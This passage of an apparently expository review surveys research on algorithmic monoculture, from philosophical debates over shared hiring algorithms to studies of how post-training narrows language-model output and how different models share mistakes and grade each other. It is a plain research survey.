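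Creel and Hellman start from the premise that excluding someone from a broad range of opportunities is a serious harm and needs a justification. An arbitrary criterion provides none, since it doesn't even serve the employer. They conclude that the rejections are wrong because they are uniform. An algorithm can pass standard tests of fairness between groups and still cause this wrong if it misjudges the same individuals every time.

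Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) give a fuller account of the harm in *Picking on the Same Person*, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that members of a just society must be able to relate to one another as equals. People need work, education and credit for that, so anyone rejected by every employer, college or lender risks becoming part of a lower class. Losing one opportunity among many does not cause this kind of harm.

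One proposed measure divides the observed share of people who fail at every institution by the share expected if the institutions decided independently. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and decide independently, all three will wrongly reject 0.1% of applicants. If all three wrongly reject 2% instead, the ratio is 20.

Bommasani and colleagues used this measure to test whether systems that share components fail the same people. Models trained on exactly the same records usually had a higher ratio than models trained on separate samples of the same data. Results for shared base models were mixed. In an experiment with photographs of faces, models built on the same large pretrained model had a lower ratio than models trained from scratch on the photographs alone, so sharing a component doesn't always make failures coincide more.

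*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains when shared data would have this effect. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group of qualified people, and all firms train their models on the same 1,000 randomly drawn records. The chance that no member of the group appears in those records is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none appears, every model may reject the whole group, and retraining on the same records won't help. If the errors come instead from random choices during training, models trained separately on the same data can make errors on different applicants.

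### A reply: the same number of people without jobs

Bommasani and colleagues concede that some people must be rejected everywhere if there are more candidates than jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model) focus their reply on this point. When all firms use the same ranking, one rejection doesn't imply rejection by all, because once one firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up is the top remaining candidate at the next.

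Their smallest case has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first. Suppose we know nothing about the algorithms and treat every ranking as equally likely. Under monoculture, both firms use the same ranking. There are six possible rankings, and C gets no job in the two that put C last. Under polyculture, each firm has its own ranking, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs. C gets no job if Firm 1 ranks A first and Firm 2 ranks B above C (2 × 3 = 6 pairs), or if Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C (another 6). C therefore gets no job in 12 of the 36 pairs, which is the same one-third risk as under monoculture.

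Under polyculture, even someone whom every algorithm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm has a different favorite.

The case with random rankings shows that the number of jobless people is the same under either system, but it doesn't show who those people are. In the earlier example with one outstanding candidate, exactly one of the three candidates is jobless under either system. The outstanding candidate is the jobless one 15% of the time with the shared algorithm and 12% of the time with less accurate but independent evaluators.

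Hedden and Raghavan also consider another version of the objection, that a biased shared algorithm will exclude an entire racial or other social group. Monoculture makes such exclusion more likely if every available algorithm places some group at the very bottom. If no algorithm is that extreme, monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but polyculture still can through an unlucky combination of rankings. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect.

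Another version of the argument is that polyculture gives more people at least some chance of a job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates have unequal claims, so spreading the chances more widely isn't always fairer. If the fair chances for two people were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first for certain would be closer to fair than tossing a coin.

They also doubt that monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C are hired again and B is still jobless. Under monoculture, the same reversal would move the last candidate to the top.

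### What remains when algorithms only screen

The reply assumes a fixed number of jobs and fully algorithmic hiring. Hedden and Raghavan chose full automation as the limiting case, reasoning that if the most extreme monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. But screening differs from hiring in a way that matters to the argument, because firms can all interview the same people, whereas once one firm hires a candidate, the others have to move down the list.

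The number of people who get an interview therefore depends on how similar the firms' rankings are. If twenty firms each interview the top quarter of the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, where twenty firms used a mix of language models, about 20% of applicants got none.

In later work on this screening stage, Creel holds that only applicants whom the algorithm passes on to a human had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan respond that this is like saying a sports team that misses the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They accept that an interview can give an applicant practice or confidence, and that human consideration may be good in itself. But they think a system with more interviews is not meaningfully better unless it changes who gets the jobs.

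Hiring errors are harder to correct when all firms screen applicants with the same algorithm. An interviewer may notice ability that the algorithm missed, but only in applicants it let through. If firms' screening errors are independent, almost every qualified applicant reaches some interviewer, but if all firms use the same screener, no interviewer can correct its false rejections. With a fixed number of jobs, correcting these errors would not reduce the number of people without work, because each rescued applicant takes a job from someone else. But if interviewers judge better than chance, the rescued applicant will usually be the stronger of the two.

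The assumption that the number of jobs is fixed can also fail. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if each firm hired everyone above a set score, and that score were the same under both systems, polyculture would produce more hires. They think real labor markets are closer to the fixed case, and say the same of college places and, approximately, of loans. Film awards are different, since every jury can honor the same actor. Much chatbot advice is like film awards in this respect, because a chatbot can recommend the same book or business plan to everyone.

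### Agency and gaming

Under a strict monoculture, in which every employer reuses one score, a rejected applicant might not be able to improve their chances at the next firm by preparing more carefully. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would consider things people can change, such as education. They also note that some of the agency polyculture offers, such as improving one's chances by sending more applications, goes mainly to people with time and money.

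The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. Suppose an applicant can either learn a trick that adds 10 points to their score on one algorithm or acquire a real skill that adds 4 points on any algorithm. If every firm uses the algorithm that the trick works on, the trick raises the applicant's score more. If firms use five different algorithms, the skill helps at every firm, but an applicant who cares most about one firm may still prefer the trick. If all firms use the average of the five scores, the trick adds 2 points and the skill adds 4. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither worry clearly favors polyculture.

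### Pooling many judgments in an ensemble

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a monoculture loses independent judgments, and so is less well informed than a polyculture, if its algorithm is no better than each of the separate ones. But a monoculture could instead use an ensemble, a single system that combines all the separate algorithms, for example by averaging their scores. An ensemble could do at least as well as the polyculture, because it could reproduce the polyculture's decisions exactly.

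In Peng and Garg's market, an applicant's success depends only on their highest score, so the information in their other scores is wasted. When errors follow a normal distribution, the average score is a better guide, so selecting on it could improve results.

Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1, with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.5. The ensemble, which averaged the firms' estimates, selected the best candidates in every comparison. With 25 firms and independent errors, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.1. Polyculture did nearly as well as the ensemble, and ordinary monoculture did worse.

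Real judgments are less independent than this. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive people, and that algorithms learn from overlapping data. These correlations reduce the advantage of polyculture, but they also weaken the ensemble. If the 25 errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging them would help only as much as averaging about 1.9 independent errors, and would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.36. All firms would share the remaining error.

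Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that ensembles are feasible. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at social media profiles, a central developer might not find it worthwhile to collect both. An ensemble of human hiring managers would need each manager's opinion of every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. They expect competition to help, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Their argument shows only that a monoculture could in principle avoid losing information.

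### Exploring unfamiliar candidates

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that monoculture discourages exploration. If a system always recommends whatever currently looks best, unfamiliar options that it underrates will stay underrated. In their model, people arrive one after another and choose between two options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability. Everyone picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people stop choosing it, and its record never recovers.

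Under monoculture, everyone sees the same record of results, while under polyculture, separate groups see only their own results and a few initial ones that everyone shares. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to leave society wrong about which option is better. If one group had a 20% chance of abandoning the better option, five independent groups would all abandon it only 0.03% of the time. The shared initial results make the actual benefit of polyculture smaller.

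In hiring, firms have to explore to some extent, because they cannot all employ the same person. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates and found that polyculture still produced better hires than ordinary monoculture and revealed more about the candidates. Combining the firms' initial information in an ensemble produced much better hires than polyculture and revealed about as much. The simulation assumes that every firm learns how well every other firm's employees perform, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is unrealistic.

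The simpler model fits chatbot recommendations better, since many users can follow the same suggestion. Even then, the loss may be modest. Hedden and Raghavan note that large platforms deliberately show some results that look less promising, and that users who have unusual tastes or ignore the recommendations explore options on everyone else's behalf.

### Predictions that data can test

If shared components cause failures to coincide, employers that use the same vendor or model should reject the same people more often than equally accurate employers that use different ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that among applicants screened by one vendor's algorithms, more were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would produce. But chance is a weak comparison, because independent employers would also agree about many applicants.

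Hedden and Raghavan assume that the number of jobs is fixed. If so, a switch to a shared algorithm should not change how many people are without jobs, but it should increase the number who never get an interview, as long as each firm interviews as many people as before. A rise in unfilled jobs would count against the assumption. This could happen if firms all pursued the same candidates or refused to hire anyone below a set score.

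Peng and Garg's model predicts that when employers share an algorithm, successful applicants will get more offers and extra applications will improve people's chances less. Researchers could test both predictions with records that follow applicants across employers.

The prediction that firms will hire weaker people is harder to test, because employers can see how their employees perform but seldom learn how rejected applicants would have done.

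## Experiments comparing models before and after post-training

When a developer publishes a base model and its later versions, researchers can measure how much less varied the model's answers become and at which stage of training this happens.

### Early findings

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, followed models through supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In summarization, reinforcement learning made a model's summaries more alike, both when it summarized the same text repeatedly and when it summarized different texts. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the study found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following.

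*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared models' output with the kind of human writing they had probably learned from. The title refers to output that varies less than that writing. The researchers collected ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books and asked models to review the same books. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the human averages for individual books covered the whole range, while Llama-2-chat's were mostly above 0.85. GPT-4's correct solutions to programming problems used a narrower range of algorithms than people's, but this was partly because a higher share of its programs were correct and efficient. Wu and colleagues suspected that preference tuning had reduced the variety, since raters like both cheerful text and efficient code.

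*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used models to simulate groups of people and compared the variation within each simulated person with the variation across the group. No model matched the diversity of real people. Preference-tuned models generally showed less diversity than counterparts with only supervised fine-tuning.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues could separate the stages more finely because Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public. They tested 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three from the Think line (which reasons step by step), three from the Instruct line (which answers directly), and six RL-Zero versions. RL-Zero training applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning.

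Karouzos and colleagues had each version answer every prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 collections covering summaries, programs, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested questions. The researchers removed the reasoning text and computed the spread of the final answers, defined as 1 minus their average embedding similarity. A spread of 0 means all 16 answers have the same embedding.

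The table shows how each stage changed the spread, in percentage points of the base model's spread, averaged over the 15 collections.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Spread left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The spread fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. Another measure, the Vendi score, converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers. Of 16 answers, about 3.4 were effectively different before post-training and about 1.8 afterwards.

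Preference tuning is therefore one of several causes of narrowing, and it was a minor one in the Think line. That line lost most of its variety earlier, when it was trained to imitate worked answers from only two other models, and little was left by the time preference tuning began. This fits the theoretical result that a model which closely copies a narrow source becomes narrow itself.

Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning and kept only 38% of the base model's spread. The second round of fine-tuning, on answers from a wider set of sources, raised this to 62%, which is the −38 in the table. This makes the case for broad training data stronger than the table suggests, since such data widened the spread of a model that had already narrowed. But the second round also dropped the reasoning text and added examples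 of calling outside software, and these changes may explain some of the increase. An experiment that varied only the number of sources would settle whether the wider set was responsible.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, preference tuning reduced spread by 63 points on a test of predicting a program's output and by 53 points on one collection of news summaries. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, preference tuning increased spread by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37.

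RL-Zero's 93% is a small loss of variety, but this suggests that training did not change these models very much, rather than that it offers a way to avoid narrowing. The RL-Zero versions had learned much less than Think. On GSM8K, the four main ones solved between 50% and 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Their reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective protected variety.

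Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether step-by-step reasoning itself causes the uniformity. They made the Think versions answer without reasoning first and concluded that this did not restore variety. Their figures support this conclusion for most collections, but not for summarization. On summaries of Reddit posts, the spread of the final Think version doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. On one set of news summaries, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, but the summaries became much worse. A judge model had preferred them to the reference summaries 98% of the time and now did so only half the time, so some of the recovered variety was probably due to poor summarizing.

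### Fewer errors or fewer ideas?

Part of this narrowing is the loss of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured that part by computing the spread twice on collections with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, the base model's spread was 0.172 for all answers and 0.135 for correct ones. For the final Think version, it was 0.051 and 0.050. The spread fell by 0.121 for all answers and by 0.085 for correct ones, so about 70% of the narrowing remains when wrong answers are excluded.

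Across all models, Karouzos and colleagues put this remaining share at less than 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and at 57–64% for mathematics. These percentages are rough. The reported share for the short programming problems is 38%, but the final Think version's scores imply about 65%.

The estimate of less than 10% could also be too low, because the two models' correct programs solve largely different problems. In this analysis, about 18% of the base model's HumanEval programs were correct, against 81% of the final Instruct version's. A model that seldom succeeds gets most of its correct answers on easy problems, where there may be fewer ways to be right.

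Narrowing makes it less useful to ask the same model a question several times. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers to each GSM8K problem raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, and Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Think is still far more accurate, but its repeated answers provide almost no independent check on one another.

This matters most when the usual answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of questions, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. Taking the most frequent answer lowered accuracy for all three models, with Think falling from 8.6% to 6.9%. A user who repeated a question to check the first answer would usually have seen the same misconception again.

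### Stories and contested questions

On creative writing prompts, the spread fell from 0.54 in the base model to about 0.20 in both Think and Instruct. The effective number of different stories among 16 dropped from 6.9 to 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred stories from the post-trained versions to those from the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero versions kept essentially all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

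The improvement in quality is probably real, but the test overstates it. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it is easy to beat. The judge is a post-trained model and may share the typicality bias found in preference data. If so, it would rate conventional stories higher partly because they are conventional.

The loss was also steep on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested questions of value. Think and Instruct each kept only 22% of the base model's spread there, while winning more than 90% of comparisons with it. Karouzos and colleagues say Think narrowed most on questions of value, but their figures are mixed. Think kept 20% of the spread on one set of news summaries, and 52% on WildBench, which they also use to test for a range of values. The loss matters more on contested questions, because a reader may lose a good deal if every answer on abortion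 or immigration makes the same point, but little if every summary of a news story does.

Answers with similar embeddings can still take opposite sides. Karouzos and colleagues also ran pairs of answers through a classifier that estimates whether one statement supports or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreements. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers were much more similar in embedding than the base model's, but they contradicted one another almost as often. Think may still have expressed different points of view, or it may only have been inconsistent.

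Wording changed in yet another way. On the story prompts, a measure of varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think. A reader comparing two of Think's stories might notice the different words before the similar plots.

### Can users get a different answer by asking?

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two effects. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt does not ask for any. Loss of steerability means that the model also becomes worse at adopting another perspective when told to. The distinction matters because a model with a narrow range of usual answers might still give others on request. For example, a chatbot that normally suggests meat dishes does little harm if it switches as soon as a user mentions being vegan.

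The experiment used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions covered six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, one copy of each model was trained toward each side, giving 12 copies per model. The copies were then tested on questions not used in training.

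After supervised fine-tuning, the 12 copies of Llama-3.1 chose the side used in their training on practically every question. The original model had chosen that side half the time on average, because each side served as the target once. Training also reduced the share of questions on which the model followed instructions to take either side from 88% to 0.9%. The share on which it recognized which answer matched a described perspective, for both sides, fell from 76% to 11%.

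The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated how well each answer followed an instruction to argue for the side that training had opposed, on a scale where 7 is full compliance and 4 is neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the copies still leaned toward the requested side. A user in an ordinary conversation would have noticed a far smaller change than the multiple-choice figures suggest.

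Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 by reinforcement learning, with a reward model that had learned from unanimous preferences for one side. Their settings, expressed as the β in the formula for the optimum, ranged from 0.2 down to 0.001. The copies chose the favored side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at 0.05, and 90% at 0.02. The formula also predicts an increase as β falls. The exact percentages are less certain, because the test compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, which together received less than half of the copies' probability after this training.

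Brief additional training restored some of the lost ability. Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama copies to recognize which answer matched which perspective, and both recognition and steerability rose above 90% on new questions. The copies mostly kept their default. A developer could therefore have a model that usually gives one answer but still gives others on request, although users would have to know that other answers were available.

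The experiment uses only one training signal, which is deliberately one-sided. Dierking and colleagues do not claim that the experiment describes deployed chatbots, whose training combines many goals.

### Models that vary more than people

Skobelev and colleagues, however, found that some post-trained models vary more than people do, which they call over-dispersion. They divided the average similarity between two answers from a model by the same figure for people. A ratio above 1 means that the model varies less than people, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies more.

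They applied this to four small post-trained models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. On CodeNet, a collection of programs that people wrote to solve set problems, the models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models produced more varied programs than human programmers did, and both Gemma models produced less varied ones.

The pattern was different on three large opinion surveys, where the models had to answer as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, the smaller Qwen model, came closest to the human level. One of the models that varied too much in programming varied too little in its survey answers.

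In the programming comparison, the human programs were all accepted solutions, but the models' programs only had to parse as valid Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore consist of different wrong solutions, a kind of variety that Karouzos and colleagues separated out.

Over-dispersion is compatible with the Olmo 3 results because one study compares models with people and the other compares them with their base versions. A model can lose much of its base version's variety and still vary more than people. The comparison with people is more relevant to whether chatbots make advice more uniform, since people would otherwise rely on other people, not on a base model.

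Further training on human answers moved all four models toward the human level, whether they started above or below it. In the surveys, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring every median ratio within 10% of 1. Fewer examples could make the ratio worse, as on one US survey, where the smaller Qwen model's ratio rose to 2.2 before coming back down. With enough human answers, supervised fine-tuning restored variety in the surveys, whereas it had removed most of the variety in Olmo 3's Think line.

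### From small open models to commercial chatbots

Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and their developers used different data and training methods. But larger models also produce narrow output. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) that OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city in the world.

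They also tested how well open models of nine sizes rank acceptable next words above unacceptable ones. A model that does this poorly cannot offer more variety without producing more nonsense. Larger models did only slightly better, which gives little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

But an example like Valparaíso cannot show which part of training is responsible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open whether the cause is pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or safety training. Researchers would need the base model and the intermediate versions to find out, as they had for Olmo 3. The 62% and 4% measured in the Think line come from one model family, and the split could be very different for a commercial laboratory's model trained with different teachers and stronger preference tuning.

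Measurements of spread within a model also do not show whether different models agree. Think and Instruct ended up with almost the same spread, but Karouzos and colleagues did not compare the two models' answers with each other.

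## Comparisons across companies: do different models give the same answers?

The Olmo 3 experiments measured how far one developer's models narrowed. To test whether different companies' models narrow toward the same answers, researchers have given them the same multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They disagree about how much convergence the data show.

### Shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests

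Public leaderboards record each model's answer to each test question, which allows large-scale comparisons. Kim and colleagues used HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. They made the same comparison on a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

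| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. Every pair of models on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

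Models with a common origin agreed more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company chose the same wrong option 6.6 percentage points more often, other things being equal, and two with the same architecture did so 7.6 points more often. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong option on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. This rose to about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

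Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with accuracy using a different measure:

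(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions should agree on 81.3% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

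Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group, leaving out models from the same developer. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes to it, although these models also differ from base models in other ways.

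Part of the trend may come from the questions. As models improve, their remaining errors are increasingly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the official answer is B but all four tested models answered D. If the key is wrong, four correct answers were counted as a shared error.

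### Models that grade other models

Shared mistakes also distort evaluations in which one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and everything else wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 12 of the 20 questions that both get wrong, the judge counts those 12 as correct, and the weaker model scores 72% instead of 60%.

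The judge underrates a stronger model. If that model gets the same 80 questions right and 10 more, the judge marks those 10 wrong. Even if the two give the same wrong answer to 6 of the remaining 10 questions, and the judge marks those 6 right, the stronger model scores 86% instead of 90%. In the leaderboard data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

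In a more realistic test, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

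Judge models also favored unrelated models that made mistakes similar to their own. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the judge's score for it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove similarity caused the higher scores. But if it did, developers who use models as raters during training would reward the mistakes that the two models share.

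### Allowing for question difficulty

Both leaderboard studies use null models that adjust for accuracy but not for differences in question difficulty, and this omission can make independent language models look dependent.

Suppose that half of the questions on a yes-or-no test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each is right 70% of the time overall, so a null model based only on accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the questions and that they will agree on 58%. But both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% overall, and they agree on 66%. The excess in both figures comes entirely from mixing easy and hard questions.

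In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalyzed the data from both leaderboards with a null model that includes difficulty. They borrowed it from educational testing, where it is called item response theory. The probability that model j is right on item i is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues estimated all of these numbers from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results, and checked whether the remainders were still correlated between models.

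When they gave every item the same difficulty, the remainders were strongly correlated, much as in the earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations became much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This null model may remove too much of the correlation between models. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, which turned HELM's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items. A wrong option that most models choose then counts as a difficult item, so their shared choice no longer counts as excess agreement. The remaining correlation shows only whether some models agree with each other more than with models in general. It can't reveal a mistake that nearly all models make because they learned from the same text.

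When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, although the models probably share much of their design and training. The correlation between OpenAI's models appeared as they added other companies' models to the analysis. If every model in a sample misses a question, the question just looks hard, so a shared weakness can be detected only when other models answer correctly.

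The same thing happened with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty programs of one type, called random forests, looked independent of one another when Jo and colleagues analyzed only the forests. Adding other types of programs to the analysis revealed that the forests made similar predictions.

A more flexible null model can't settle the question, because a sufficiently flexible one can explain any pattern of agreement, as Jo and colleagues prove. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which causes of agreement not to count as evidence of monoculture. For HELM, they conclude that the data can't show whether the models are independent or so similar that their similarity can't be detected. For the Hugging Face leaderboard, Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists, because the models form two clusters that match their developers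 and model families better than their skills.

Unadjusted agreement also matters to someone who asks several chatbots for advice. If three models give the same wrong answer, it misleads the user whether the cause is a hard question or shared training. Consulting a person could help if the models share a blind spot that people don't have, but a person may give the same wrong answer if the question misleads almost everyone.

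### Tests on models from 2026

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers. On average, pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted, with an excess of roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

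The baseline allows for tempting wrong answers, but it estimates how often both models are wrong from their overall error rates alone. In the example with easy and hard questions, this method would predict that both models are wrong in 18% of the cases where at least one is, while the true figure is 28%. Some of the excess may therefore still come from differences in question difficulty.

Tieman and Markou also collected 190,000 answers from the same models to 100 open-ended prompts and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. Models that gave similar answers were not noticeably more likely to share mistakes on the tests. The average excess was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar answers and 0.139 for the pairs with the least similar.

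Another measure, based on file compression, did predict shared mistakes. A compression program stores repeated patterns only once, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. After Tieman and Markou removed the part of this effect that came from using the same characters equally often, the pairs with the least in common had an average excess of 0.086, compared with 0.167 for those with the most. The relationship was modest, and they did not test whether combining dissimilar models improves decisions.

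The format of a test can produce shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. The pattern also depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After a stricter scoring rule removed the effect of letter preference on guesses, only a marginal excess remained.

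### The "Artificial Hivemind" study

The best-known evidence on open questions comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 26,070 queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, choosing ones that allow many good answers, such as requests for slogans, stories and ideas. They gave 100 of these queries to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per query from each model, using settings meant to allow variety. The paper reports results for 25 of the models in detail.

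When a model answered the same query repeatedly, the average embedding similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and query. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the two models compared. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Answers to different queries scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

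Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success, but they come from the same company.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each query and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If each model had its own distinct style and ideas, they would all have come from one.

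The study's best-known example is a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers' embeddings in two dimensions and found a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### How similar are genuinely different ideas?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

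The answers therefore consist of one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters described. The two-dimensional plot hid this because it kept only a fraction of the variation in the embeddings. In the newer data, such plots kept between 25% and 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and encoder.

The models' answers still look similar after this correction. Two answers drawn at random from the newer pool have about a 65% chance of both mentioning a river, compared with about 81% for the original pool. But time is an unusually uniform topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eleven others, including love, food and the internet, and across all twelve, the most common idea for each topic accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. This is still considerable agreement for a pool of 15 models from three companies.

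Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of the similarity scores affects more of the original study. Answers to unrelated queries are a weak comparison because they share neither topic nor format. They instead measured the similarity of answers to the same query that used different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They identified different ideas both by clustering the embeddings and by having a model label the texts.

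| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (found by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |

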